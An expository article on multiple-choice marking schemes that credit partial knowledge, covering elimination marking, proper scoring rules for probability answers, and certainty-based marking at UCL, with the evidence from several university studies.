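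Van Wijk and colleagues (2025) conclude that removing formula scoring may give more valid results if a school only wants to track the growth of students' knowledge. They recommend that schools that keep it teach students how the rule works and look out for those who lose marks because of how they approach the test. They also suggest certainty-based marking for schools that want to assess self-monitoring, since it can distinguish a student who lacks knowledge from one who is confident and wrong.

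## Marking that credits partial knowledge: elimination and probability answers

A candidate who has narrowed five options to two knows more than one who has no idea, but both may choose "don't know". Examiners can record the difference by changing what candidates write down. In *elimination marking*, candidates cross out every option they believe is wrong. With *probability answers*, they divide 100% among the options according to how likely each is to be correct, in their view.

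### Crossing out wrong options

*The Assessment of Partial Knowledge* (Coombs, Milholland and Womer, 1956) discusses how to credit partial knowledge. Under the usual elimination rule for a question with five options, a candidate gains a quarter of a mark for each wrong option she crosses out and loses a full mark if she crosses out the right one. If she thinks an option has a probability q of being right, crossing it out brings her (1-q)/4 - q marks on average, which is positive when q is below 20%. She should therefore cross out any option that seems less likely to be right than a random pick.

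Arnold and Arnold later proposed a less generous rule, which Vanderoost and colleagues call adapted scoring. A candidate who crosses out x wrong options and keeps the right one earns x/((n-x)(n-1)) marks, where n is the number of options. Anyone who crosses out the right answer loses a fixed amount, which the examiner can set at 1/(n-1), as in formula scoring. The table applies both rules to a five-option question whose right answer is A.

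| What the candidate believes | Options crossed out | Usual elimination rule | Adapted rule | Formula scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of A | B, C, D, E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Torn between A and B | C, D, E | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 on average from a guess |
| Sure only that E is wrong | E | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 on average from a guess |
| No idea | None | 0 | 0 | 0 for a blank |
| Torn between B and C | A, D, E | -1/2 | -1/4 | -1/4 |
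| Sure of C | A, B, D, E | -1/4 | -1/4 | -1/4 |

The usual rule gives three-quarters of a mark to a candidate who cannot decide between two options, so average scores rise. An examiner who switches to it from formula scoring has to write harder questions or raise the pass mark. The rule also has an odd effect on mistaken candidates. If the correct answer is A, a candidate who is sure of C loses only a quarter of a mark, because she has correctly crossed out B, D and E, while one who crosses out only A loses a full mark.

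The adapted rule avoids both problems, but it can reward candidates for hiding their doubt. Suppose a candidate thinks A is 60% likely to be right and B 40%. Under the usual rule, keeping both options earns her 0.75, while choosing A alone earns 0.5 on average, so she does best to show her doubt. Under the adapted rule, keeping both earns only 0.375, while choosing A still averages 0.5. The two choices have the same average mark only if she thinks A and B are equally likely. A cautious candidate can still keep both options to avoid the risk of guessing, but a candidate who wants the highest average mark should pick the one she thinks is even slightly more likely.

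### Medical examinations in Leuven

Vanderoost and colleagues tried the adapted rule in real examinations at KU Leuven in Belgium in 2016. The 683 students, all in the first or second year of a master's degree in medicine, took a 40-question paper in paediatrics and an 80-question paper in gynaecology. First-years had elimination marking in paediatrics and formula scoring in gynaecology, and second-years had the reverse. The researchers could not assign students at random, so they adjusted for each student's grades that year, sex and choice of examination date. After this adjustment, the marking rule had no significant effect on scores in either subject.

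Almost all the students used the new way of answering, keeping two or more options on between 15% and 19% of the questions. Compared with formula scoring, blanks fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points and single choices by 11.2 points. Roughly a third of these answers therefore replaced blanks, and the rest replaced single choices.

The researchers treat the drop in single choices as indirect evidence that students guessed less. This is reasonable, because a student who can keep two options no longer has to gamble on one. Less guessing may also explain why the average score did not rise. Students who would have left a blank gained a fraction of a mark by crossing out an option, while those who would have guessed, and leaned towards the right answer, gave up some of their expected gain. These effects could roughly cancel out across a class, even though bolder and more cautious students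 would fare differently.

In gynaecology, elimination marking also removed a difference between the sexes in the number of questions left blank. At the first sitting, women left 8.4 questions blank under formula scoring and men left 6.6. Under elimination marking, women left 2.6 blank and men 2.8. Paediatrics showed no such difference under either rule.

The evidence on anxiety is weaker. After the students received their grades, 27% of them answered a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral. Agreement that stress levels were high averaged 3.63 for formula scoring and 3.10 for elimination marking. But when the researchers asked directly whether formula scoring would cause more stress, the average was 2.92, which did not differ significantly from neutral. Students had no clear preference for either method, and agreed strongly (4.40) that elimination took longer.

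Some students and teachers also objected to giving a future doctor marks for an answer that left a dangerous treatment as a possibility. The adapted rule limits this problem. Partial knowledge always earns less than half a mark, so nobody can reach a pass mark of 50% on doubtful answers alone.

### Mental effort and the size of the penalty

Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025), in *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, reached a much less favourable view. They ran three studies, two with science students recruited online and one with students at Swansea University in Wales. In the first, 64 participants answered 40 general science questions, half by elimination and half by choosing one answer with no penalty for errors. They rated the mental effort of each format from 1 to 9. Elimination averaged 7.34 and single choice 4.80,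 a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, calculated from the published standard errors. Of the 63 who answered a question about their preference, 78% preferred single choice, 8% preferred elimination and 14% had no preference.

Participants who crossed out the right answer lost 4 points on a question worth 4, regardless of how many wrong options they had crossed out. If that loss was their whole score for the question, as the wording suggests, a confident mistake lost a full mark, four times the penalty in Leuven. Newton and colleagues repeated the study to test the effect of the penalty, with 50 new participants who scored zero if they crossed out the right answer.

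| | With the 4-point penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 64 | 50 |
| Mental effort, elimination | 7.34 | 6.68 |
| Mental effort, single choice | 4.80 | 5.14 |
| Found single choice easier | 83% | 66% |
| Preferred single choice | 78% | 72% |

Removing the penalty reduced the effort of elimination by 0.42 standard deviations. The gap between the two formats shrank from 2.54 points to 1.54, partly because the second group happened to rate single choice as slightly harder. The penalty therefore explains between a quarter and two-fifths of the extra effort. It explains even less of the preference for single choice, which barely changed. Newton and colleagues report that significantly fewer people found single choice easier without the penalty, but a standard chi-squared test on their published counts gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold for significance.

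Most of the extra effort remained even with no penalty, so a smaller penalty would probably not have removed it either. Candidates have to judge every option separately, which takes work whatever the penalty. The penalty might matter more in a real examination, because the online participants received a flat payment and the instructions told them only how an actual test would have scored their answers.

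The third group consisted of 90 Swansea students who had already taken elimination questions in examinations that counted towards their degrees. Among them, 53% preferred single choice and 32% preferred elimination, a much narrower margin than online. Practice may make elimination more acceptable, but only 13% of the students invited completed the survey, so those who answered may not be typical.

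A more important difference is that students in Leuven compared elimination with a format that also penalised errors, while students in Swansea compared it with one that didn't. Newton and colleagues cite the 2013 study by Bond and colleagues, *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, in which both formats had penalties and students preferred elimination. An examiner who already subtracts marks can therefore introduce elimination without much resistance, but one who doesn't would be asking students to accept both harder work and the new risk of losing marks.

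### Dividing 100% among the options

Elimination marking still doesn't distinguish a candidate who thinks two options are equally likely from one who thinks one of them is 75% likely to be correct. To tell them apart, an examiner has to ask for probabilities. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti examined ways to do this in a 1965 article, *Methods for Discriminating Levels of Partial Knowledge Concerning a Test Item*. He held that partial knowledge exists and that examiners can and should detect it. A candidate's probabilities show how much she knows, so the examiner no longer has to separate knowledge from guessing.

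This works only under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest probabilities. Shuford, Albert and Massengill set out the conditions for such a rule in a 1966 article on "admissible probability measurement". For questions with two possible answers, they gave a method for generating an almost unlimited number of proper rules. For questions with more than two, they proved that the logarithmic rule is the only proper one whose score depends only on the probability given to the right answer, according to Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007).

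To see why some rules reward honesty and others do not, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities the candidate actually assigns to the options, and r₁, r₂ and so on the ones she writes down. Each set adds up to 1.

A *linear rule* scores a candidate by the probability she wrote for the right answer. Her expected score is p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + ..., where p is how likely she thinks each option is and r is the probability she writes for it. Moving probability from a less likely option to the most likely one raises her expected score, so she should put 100% on the option she thinks most likely, however unsure she is.

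A *quadratic rule* pays twice the probability written for the right answer, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities written. Her expected score is

2(p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + ...) - (r₁² + r₂² + ...) = (p₁² + p₂² + ...) - [(r₁ - p₁)² + (r₂ - p₂)² + ...].

The first bracket on the right depends only on what she believes, so her answer cannot change it. The second is a sum of squares, so it is zero when every r equals the matching p and positive otherwise. Reporting probabilities that differ from her beliefs therefore lowers her expected score.

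A *logarithmic rule* gives the logarithm of the probability written for the right answer. If a candidate believes the options have probabilities p₁, p₂, ... and writes r₁, r₂, ..., her expected score is p₁ ln r₁ + p₂ ln r₂ + .... Moving a tiny amount of probability, e, from option 2 to option 1 changes it by about e(p₁/r₁ - p₂/r₂). If the two ratios differ, she can gain by moving probability to the option with the larger one. Her expected score is therefore highest when p/r is the same for every option. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that ratio must be 1, so she again does best to write down what she believes.

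Suppose a candidate assigns probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% to a question's four options. So that the rules can be compared, each one in the table is scaled to give 1 mark for 100% on the right answer and 0 for 25% on each option. Bickel recommends this scaling for the proper rules.

| | Linear | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60% option is right | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| The 25% option is right | 0 | -0.25 | 0 |
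| The 10% option is right | -0.20 | -0.65 | -0.66 |
| The 5% option is right | -0.27 | -0.78 | -1.16 |
| Expected mark if she reports her beliefs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected mark if she puts 100% on her favourite | 0.47 | -0.07 | Minus infinity |

Under the linear rule, she can nearly double her expected mark by claiming a certainty she does not have. She then gains 1 mark if right and loses a third of a mark if wrong, the same as under formula scoring.

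Under the quadratic rule, a student's score depends partly on how they divide probability among the wrong options, which students may find hard to accept. Dees, Gilliam and Kwinn, in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules in an Absolute Grading Environment*, give the example of two students who both put 70% on the right answer. One spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the wrong options, while the other puts it all on one of them and gets a lower score. When Bickel rescored Stanford University examinations with the quadratic rule, about 6% of the students on a typical question would have scored less than a classmate who had given the right answer a lower probability. On one question, more than 28% would have.

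The choice of rule matters much less over a whole exam. For the 1,030 Stanford students in Bickel's sample, total scores under the quadratic and logarithmic rules had a rank correlation of 0.991.

### What students did with probabilities

James Bruno, an American education researcher, developed a practical version of this approach. In *A Comparative Study between the Conventional MCQ Scores*, Ghadermarzi, Yazdani and colleagues credit him with information referenced testing, later renamed confidence-based assessment. The method used a modified form of admissible probability measurement, which Abedi and Bruno (1993), in *Concurrent Validity of the Information Referenced Testing Format Using MCW-APM Scoring Methods*, presented as a response to guessing on ordinary right-or-wrong tests. Bruno also used the method to evaluate economics courses and in academic support for students.

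University courses in decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provide better evidence of how well students judge probabilities. Bickel's *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (2010) describes a midterm examination of 15 four-option questions, marked with a logarithmic rule. A perfect paper earned 100 marks, and a student who put 25% on every option got 0. Over five semesters, 1,030 students gave 61,800 probabilities.

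Bickel grouped the students' probabilities into bands five percentage points wide and checked how often the options in each band were right. In most bands, the share of correct options was close to the stated probability, within the range expected 99% of the time if students were perfectly calibrated. The exceptions were the bands around 2.5%, 67.5%, 92.5% and 97.5%. He concluded that students can reliably give calibrated probabilities.

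That conclusion needs some qualification. Almost 40% of the probabilities were below 5%, mostly for options that students could easily rule out. The exceptions included the two highest bands, which contain the answers people are least likely to check before acting on them. Pooling the students' answers also hides individual differences, since one student's overconfidence can offset another's caution. The lowest score in the sample, -50, went to a very confident student. These students had also chosen a course about probability, practised on weekly quizzes and known the marking rule from the first day, when some of their classmates dropped out. Candidates in an ordinary examination might do considerably worse.

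Teachers learned things from the probabilities that ordinary answers would have hidden. On one question in an examination taken by 166 students, the average probability given to the right answer was only 69%, although 81% of the students thought it the most likely, which would normally suggest that the class had mastered the topic. On another question, the average for the right answer was below 25%, so the class did worse than people who knew nothing and said so. The average for one wrong answer was more than twice as high, which gave the teacher a specific misconception to correct.

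Dees and colleagues used a gentler rule in a decision analysis course at West Point, the American military academy, because they wanted future officers to learn to weigh risks. They scaled the quadratic rule so that each question earned between 0 and 5 points, and spreading probability evenly across the options earned 62.5%, a high fail. On the first set of problems, 16 of the 74 cadets put all their probability on one option every time, as in an ordinary test, and only three of them got full marks.

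The cadets averaged 75%, compared with the 70% they would have got by naming a single answer to each question. The higher average is not evidence that they had learned more, because a cadet who admitted complete ignorance on a question got more than half marks, while a wrong answer under ordinary marking would have scored nothing. The new rule raised the scores of 41 cadets and lowered those of 15. The course had no earlier classes with similar problem sets for comparison, so the results cannot show whether the rule improved the cadets' judgement of risk.

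### Why these designs stayed rare

Under both methods, candidates have to do more than choose an answer. In Leuven, respondents to a questionnaire agreed most strongly that elimination took more time. At West Point, 63 of the 67 cadets who answered a survey had spent at least as long on the problems as they would have under ordinary marking. In a timed examination, extra time per question means fewer questions. Longer tests are usually more reliable, so this could offset part of the benefit of the more detailed answers.

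Candidates also have to understand an unfamiliar rule. Of the Leuven students, 95% said the instructions were clear, but they had received a lecture, a web page and an online practice module. Only 30 of the 67 cadets correctly predicted how the quadratic rule would affect their grade, and two of the 74 got no credit for some problems because their probabilities added up to more than 100%. A student who misunderstands such a rule can lose marks for reasons unrelated to the subject, and critics made the same complaint about the SAT's deduction. Marking is no longer a serious obstacle, since computers can do the arithmetic. *Singular Choices for Multiple Choice* describes software that generates tests and scores partial knowledge automatically.

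Another difficulty with the logarithmic rule is that it sets no limit on what a candidate can lose. In Bickel's examination, a perfect answer to one question earned 6.7 marks. A student who gave the right answer a probability of 1% lost 15.5 marks, and one who gave it 0% scored minus infinity. Bickel enforced this score, so the student had to drop the course or fail it. He argued that an engineer whose walkway collapses faces worse consequences, and that nobody working under time pressure should be completely certain that an option is wrong.

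Students could protect themselves by asking him to replace every zero with a small probability of their choice, such as 0.1%. That kept them in the course, but they still lost almost 27 marks out of 100 if they had given the right answer a zero. An examiner could instead cap the loss, but Dees and colleagues point out that the rule would then no longer be strictly proper. They also rejected the logarithmic rule because West Point required fixed grading standards, while instructors who use the rule usually rank the students and set grades afterwards. Unadjusted marks can look alarmingly low. The average was 35 in one class of 40 that Bickel taught at Texas A&M University.

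High stakes can also undermine the honesty these rules are supposed to encourage. The proofs assume that a student wants the highest average mark. A risk-averse student does better to move her probabilities towards an even spread, while one competing for a limited number of top grades may do better to exaggerate. Bickel calculated that a cautious student would shift her answers by no more than about three percentage points if no question counted for more than roughly 1.5% of the course. This is easy to arrange in a course with several kinds of coursework, but harder in a short examination that decides whether someone passes.

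Examiners can keep some of the benefit while asking for much simpler answers. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science* describes a scheme at University College London in which students gave one answer and chose one of three levels of certainty. The marks roughly follow the logarithmic rule.

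## Certainty-based marking at University College London

Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London (UCL), thought medical students could do well in ordinary tests without thinking much. A strong student's first answer was usually right, so she had little reason to check it, while weaker students tried to keep up by rote learning. In 1994 he and colleagues in several London physiology departments started a project to make students consider how reliable each answer was.

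The software was first called LAPTTOP, the London Agreed Protocol for Teaching and Testing of Physiology. *Certainty-based marking at UCL and Imperial College* (Gardner-Medwin and Curtin, 2006) reports that the name was shortened to LAPT as teachers of other medical subjects adopted the software, mainly at UCL and Charing Cross. The method's name also changed, from confidence-based marking to certainty-based marking (CBM).

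Asking candidates how sure they are was not new. *Certainty-Based Self-Assessment in Higher Education* traces CBM to the "degrees of certitude" that Leclercq proposed for multiple-choice quizzes in the 1980s. In his 1995 article on the scheme, Gardner-Medwin cites de Finetti and the statisticians I. J. Good and A. P. Dawid, but not Leclercq.

At first students used the scheme only to test themselves. They entered an answer into the program, then a certainty level, and then saw whether the answer was right. If they began to doubt the answer while choosing a level, they could go back and change it. In 2001 UCL also began to use CBM in parts of the *summative* examinations (those that count towards a student's results) in the first two years of medicine. Gardner-Medwin says in the chapter *Confidence-Based Marking* that this was partly because students wanted it.

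### The rule and its switching points

The table shows the marks for each level. A blank scores 0, and p is the probability that the answer is right.

| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | Below 67% |
| 2 | 2 | -2 | 4p - 2 | Between 67% and 80% |
| 3 | 3 | -6 | 9p - 6 | Above 80% |

A student whose answer has probability p of being correct expects p marks at level 1, 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2 at level 2, and 3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6 at level 3. Levels 1 and 2 give the same expected mark when p = 4p - 2, so p = 2/3. Levels 2 and 3 give the same expected mark when 4p - 2 = 9p - 6, so p = 4/5.

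The threshold formula t = L/(1+L) gives the same results. Moving from level 1 to level 2 earns one more mark if the answer is right and loses two more if it is wrong, so L is 2 and the threshold is 2/3. Moving from level 2 to level 3 also earns one more mark if the answer is right but loses four more if it is wrong, so L is 4 and the threshold is 4/5. A wrong answer at level 1 loses nothing, so a student never gains by leaving a blank.

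Misstating her certainty lowers a student's expected mark in either direction.

| How sure she is | Expected mark at level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 | 0.20 | -1.05 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.80 | 2.55 |

A student who is 75% sure of an answer scores a quarter of a mark less on average by choosing level 1 or level 3 than by choosing level 2. The scheme is therefore a proper scoring rule, but a coarse one, because it records only which of three bands her certainty falls in. It limits the loss on any question to 6 marks, whereas the logarithmic rule sets no limit.

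Small changes to the marks can destroy this property. Gardner-Medwin describes a scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3 marks, which another author had wrongly credited to the London project. A student with probability p of being right would then expect C(2p - 1) marks at certainty level C. Whenever she is more than 50% sure, level 3 gives the highest expected mark. Nobody need be less than 50% sure on a true/false question, so levels 1 and 2 could only lower the expected marks of students who took the instructions at face value.

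Other schemes are proper but hard to remember. Hassmén and Hunt used five levels, with marks from 20 to 100 for right answers and from 10 down to -120 for wrong ones. Gardner-Medwin thought students should be able to see the risks they were taking, so he kept to three levels and small whole numbers. He also avoided labels such as "very sure", because people mean different things by them.

Gardner-Medwin's thresholds suit true/false questions best. With five options, the answer a student thinks most likely may have only a 30% chance of being right, and level 1 covers probabilities from 20% to 67%. He tried lower penalties of 1 and 4 marks for these questions, which move the thresholds to 50% and 75%. But in more than 10,000 answers from people practising for a medical admissions test, the levels that beginners chose fitted the original thresholds better.

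### Two students with the same number right

Suppose two students each answer 100 true/false questions and get 75 right. Both choose level 3 for 40 questions, level 2 for 20 and level 1 for 40. The first can tell her reliable answers from her doubtful ones, while the second is right equally often at every level.

| Level | Questions | First student: right | Marks | Second student: right | Marks |
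|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 38 | 102 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 22 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 144 | 75 | 80 |

Number-right scoring would give both students 75. Under CBM the first gets nearly twice as many marks as the second, who would have scored 100 by choosing level 2 throughout. The second student lost marks by choosing different certainty levels when he could not really tell which of his answers were more likely to be right.

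### How well students judged their answers

The first published data came from seven weeks of anonymous self-tests on a bank of 376 true/false physiology questions. Gardner-Medwin analysed 107 sessions, in which the program displayed 6,950 questions. Students chose level 3 for almost half of these questions.

| Certainty level | Range in which it is the best choice | Right answers, all | Men | Women |
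|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50-67% | 56% | 56% | 57% |
| 2 | 67-80% | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| 3 | 80-100% | 83% | 82% | 85% |

All the averages fall within the right range, and Gardner-Medwin concluded that the students were well calibrated on average. But if students had used level 3 only when they were at least 80% likely to be right, many of their answers at that level should have been almost certain to be right, and the average should have been well above the actual 83%. Some of the answers at level 3 probably belonged at level 2.

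Gardner-Medwin reports a comparison of 331 students, each of whom had answered about 500 true/false questions in end-of-year examinations and about 1,000 in voluntary exercises. Their success rates at every certainty level differed significantly between the two settings, and they used level 3 more cautiously in the examinations.

*Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) examined 17 summative examinations at UCL. Each had 250 to 300 true/false questions and more than 300 students, who had practised with self-tests and mock examinations. At each certainty level, most students' success rates fell within the range for which that level was the best choice.

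Students who misjudged their certainty were usually underconfident. Gardner-Medwin's slides *Confidence-Based Marking* describe one examination in which 41 students (14%) were significantly underconfident and two were significantly overconfident. An underconfident student might be right on 83% of her answers at level 1, 89% at level 2 and 99% at level 3. She would have earned more marks by choosing level 3 for nearly every answer.

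Gardner-Medwin compensated such students by taking all the answers a student gave at one certainty level and re-marking them at whichever level gave the highest total. Suppose a student is right on 28 of 40 answers at level 3. The normal rule gives 84 - 72 = 12 marks, but the same answers would earn 56 - 24 = 32 at level 2, so the student gets 32. Across the 17 examinations, this adjustment raised scores by 1.2% on average. Correcting for underconfidence raised the score by more than 2% on 18% of papers, and correcting for overconfidence did so on 3%.

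The adjustment makes it hard for a student to blame a fail on poor calibration, but it also means that students lose far fewer marks for general overconfidence. A student who claims level 3 for every answer and gets 75 out of 100 right would normally score 75. After adjustment he scores 100, as if he had chosen level 2 each time. Students still gain marks by sorting reliable answers from doubtful ones.

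### Reliability and the prediction of other answers

Gardner-Medwin measured reliability by correlating students' scores on the odd-numbered questions with those on the even-numbered ones. He also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of reliability based on how consistently students perform across all the questions. He scored the same answer sheets both ways, using the adjusted totals for CBM.

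| Average of 17 examinations | Number-right score | CBM score |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.887 | 0.924 |
| Correlation with the same kind of score on the other half | 0.814 | 0.859 |
| Correlation with the number-right score on the other half | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| Bottom third of the class: same kind of score on the other half | 0.428 | 0.560 |
| Bottom third of the class: number-right score on the other half | 0.428 | 0.460 |

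CBM was more reliable, especially among the weakest students, the group in which examiners have to decide who passes. The correlations in that group are lower partly because its members have similar scores, which leaves less real difference to detect.

The gain probably comes from giving less weight to guesses. Suppose a student guesses at 50 true/false questions she knows nothing about. Her number of right answers depends on luck, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Under number-right scoring, a known answer earns half a mark more than a guess, on average, so 3.5 marks of luck are worth about seven known answers. Under CBM she guesses at level 1, and the standard deviation is still 3.5 marks. But a known answer at level 3 earns 3 marks, 2.5 more than the average guess, so the same luck is worth only 1.4 known answers.

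The penalties also add some luck. A student who is 90% sure does best to choose level 3, where a slip leaves her 9 marks worse off than a right answer. That difference is worth 3.6 known answers, whereas a slip under number-right scoring loses the worth of two. Theory therefore does not guarantee that CBM reduces the effect of luck in a real examination, and the UCL data are needed to show that it did.

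### Rescaled scores and pass marks

Raw CBM marks look low. *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* (Gardner-Medwin, 2013) reports that students who get 80% of their answers right typically get only half the maximum mark. This worries students, and an examiner cannot simply keep the old pass mark.

Gardner-Medwin's first solution was to rescale the totals. He set blind guessing at 0% and a perfect paper at 100% for both kinds of score, then raised the CBM score to the power 0.6. A student who gets 80% of the answers right on a true/false test and averages 1.5 CBM marks per question has a rescaled number-right score of 60%, because guessing would get about half the answers right. The CBM score becomes (1.5 - 0.5)/(3 - 0.5) = 40%, and 0.4 to the power 0.6 is 0.58, or 58%. Across the 17 examinations, the average scores were 55.0% for CBM and 53.3% for number-right scoring. A pass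 mark set for one would therefore fail a similar number of students under the other, though not always the same students.

Rescaling might seem to explain some of the improvement in reliability, because stretching part of a scale can change a correlation. It cannot change the order of the students. In 2013 Gardner-Medwin reanalysed data from 17 UCL medical examinations with rank correlations, which depend only on that order. He also tried a simpler score, the percentage of right answers plus a bonus for using the levels well:

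bonus = 0.1 × (average CBM mark - average mark if every answer had the same suitable level).

The first student in the example above averaged 1.44 marks per question. With 75% right, the best single certainty level to use throughout is 2, which would have averaged 1. Her bonus is 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points, so she gets 79.4%. The second student averaged 0.80, so loses 2 points and gets 73%. In the UCL examinations, bonuses were typically between 2 and 5 points.

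Adding the bonus raised the rank correlation between the two halves from 0.80 to 0.86. A number-right examination would need 57% more questions to match that (about 390 instead of 250). Gardner-Medwin chose the multiplier of 0.1 because it gave the best reliability in these same examinations, which could overstate the gain. But the ordinary CBM average, which doesn't use the multiplier, gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.87, so the gain in reliability comes from the certainty levels, not from rescaling.

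It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from measuring medical knowledge better. A consistent skill at judging one's own certainty may raise reliability here, as consistent boldness may have done in the Dutch progress tests. Gardner-Medwin accepts that this skill explains part of the improvement, but replies that CBM scores on one half of an examination also predicted the number of right answers on the other half better than number-right scores did. In his slides he argues that this can only be because CBM measures knowledge more efficiently.

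The test is a good one because the result being predicted does not depend on certainty levels. If CBM measured exactly the same ability as number-right scoring, but with less luck, its correlation with number-right scores on the other half should be √(0.859 × 0.814), or 0.836. The actual correlation was 0.829, so the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Among the bottom third of students, the expected correlation is 0.49 and the actual one 0.46, which suggests that skill in using certainty levels matters more among weak students.

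Even a small difference of this kind removes much of the advantage. In the 2013 analysis, the bonus raised the power to predict the same kind of score by 57%, but plain accuracy by only 16%. An examiner who cares only about the number of right answers should therefore expect the smaller benefit, though one who thinks medical knowledge includes judging how much one knows can reasonably claim more.

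Both scores also came from examinations in which students knew that certainty counted. The comparison is precise because the students, questions and answers were identical, but it cannot show how the same students would have done in an ordinary examination. They might have answered more quickly, for example, leaving time for extra questions.

### Does CBM reward careful thinking?

Gardner-Medwin's educational argument is that students gain from finding reasons to doubt an answer as well as reasons to trust it. The expected marks support this. Suppose a student is 75% sure that a statement is true. At level 2 she expects 1 mark. Checking the statement against something else she knows would make her 95% sure half the time and only 55% sure the other half. She gives the same answer in either case and is still right 75% of the time, so the check would not raise her expected mark under number-right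 scoring. Under certainty-based marking, she can choose level 3 in the first case and level 1 in the second, which raises her expected mark to (2.55 + 0.55)/2 = 1.55.

Gardner-Medwin wants students to check their hunches, and his slides illustrate this with a puzzle about a rubbish skip. The council leaves the skip in his road on the Sunday after the second Saturday of each month, and the audience has to say whether this is usually the third Sunday. Many people have a hunch that it is. With a calendar, they can work out in a few minutes that it is the second Sunday, except in months that begin on a Sunday, when it is the third. Gardner-Medwin complains that many students stop at the hunch because hunches are usually good enough to pass examinations.

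The marking rule clearly rewards this kind of checking, but it is less clear whether students check more or learn more as a result. In a 1998 evaluation, 67% of students rated CBM useful or very useful, and some said it made them think or stopped them rushing. One described getting a -6 as "quite a shock". In the early self-tests, students declined to use the certainty levels, or never varied them, in only 12% of sessions, although their examinations did not yet use CBM. These findings show that students accepted the scheme, but not whether they learned more from it.

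Imperial College London used CBM mainly for self-tests. Curtin and Gardner-Medwin (2013), in *Self-tests with certainty-based-marking in early years of medical course*, describe about 2,100 questions in 58 exercises for the first two years of the medical degree. Students wrote most of the exercises and academics checked them. Anyone could repeat an exercise as often as they liked, and they saw an explanation after each answer. Imperial also tried CBM in clinical seminars, where teachers linked the certainty levels to practical decisions, such as whether to proceed or to confirm first.

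Students who did the Imperial self-tests got better examination results than those who did not. Keen students are more likely to do optional exercises and to do well anyway, so this is weak evidence that the tests helped. It is even weaker evidence for CBM, since the tests also offered practice and explanations. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues used a stronger design, in which groups of students swapped conditions. They report in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* that students liked the course more with CBM but did no better in the final examination.

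CBM's effect on doctors is unknown. REAP's *Chat Transcript for Session Topic* (2007), from a Scottish project on university assessment, records an online conference discussion of whether CBM had produced more logical or proficient clinicians. Nancy Curtin, who ran the scheme at Imperial, said that it had not been in use there long enough to affect graduates. Gardner-Medwin pointed out that senior clinicians often overestimate how sure they should be, which is a reason to teach calibration but not evidence that CBM teaches it. He also said that the worst-calibrated students were very weak ones who were overconfident.

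### Objections and replies

Teachers often suspected that CBM would test personality and favour men. In the early self-tests, men chose level 3 for 58% of questions and women for 31%, but the men in this group of volunteers also knew more, with 71% of answers right compared with 64%. If the women had been choosing low levels for answers they knew, they would have been right much more often than the men at levels 1 and 2, but the difference was only one percentage point.

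In the larger comparison, of 190 women and 141 men, success rates also did not differ significantly at any level, in either examinations or voluntary exercises. According to Gardner-Medwin, the relationship between CBM scores and the percentage of right answers was almost identical across UCL's ethnic groups too. Most of these students had already practised, and he accepts that groups might differ when they first use the scheme. The evidence is reassuring for UCL, but it does not cover examinations where students have had little preparation for CBM.

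A related objection is that CBM punishes diffident people of either sex. The University of Nottingham's *Certainty based marking* repeats it, warning teachers that the method may disadvantage risk-averse students. Gardner-Medwin replies that ordinary negative marking is worse for them. In UCL's earlier medical examinations, students gained as many marks for a right answer as they lost for a wrong one. Gardner-Medwin (2005), in a conference abstract on *Confidence-Based Marking*, argues that this can harm students who take too literally the advice not to guess.

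The arithmetic supports him when the caution is mild. Under the old rule, a student who is 70% sure of a true/false answer and leaves it blank gives up an average of 0.4 of a mark out of 1. Under CBM she can answer at level 1 instead of level 2, which loses her an average of only 0.1 of a mark out of 3. Severe diffidence still loses far more, since a student who is 95% sure and chooses level 1 gives up an average of 1.6 marks. Underconfidence required a sizeable correction on 18% of papers, so the objection has some force and the correction mattered.

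Gardner-Medwin also argues that students who are poorly calibrated should find out that they are. In self-tests, the program showed students how often they had been right at each certainty level so that they could adjust. He considers this especially important in medicine, where a confident wrong diagnosis can harm patients.

Some teachers thought the scheme too complicated. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin replied that students understood it easily once they tried it, and that staff who had not tried it were much harder to convince. Curtin said negative totals usually occurred only on a student's first attempt. Gardner-Medwin and Curtin also warn that students need practice to use CBM well. UCL students had plenty of chances to practise, so their experience does not show that CBM would be simple in a one-off examination.

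At the 2007 conference, one participant asked whether students saw the levels as a way to hedge their bets. Gardner-Medwin answered that students always do best to estimate their chance of being right and report it. As with other penalties, this advice holds only for a student who wants the highest average mark. A student just above the pass mark may do better to choose level 1 even when she is 85% sure. Another participant asked whether the stated levels were partly subjective, and whether students differed in how they rated themselves. Gardner-Medwin answered that some students are naturally overconfident or diffident, and that students need practice to become well calibrated. In his slides, he argues that a stated level of confidence is no more subjective than the choice of an answer.

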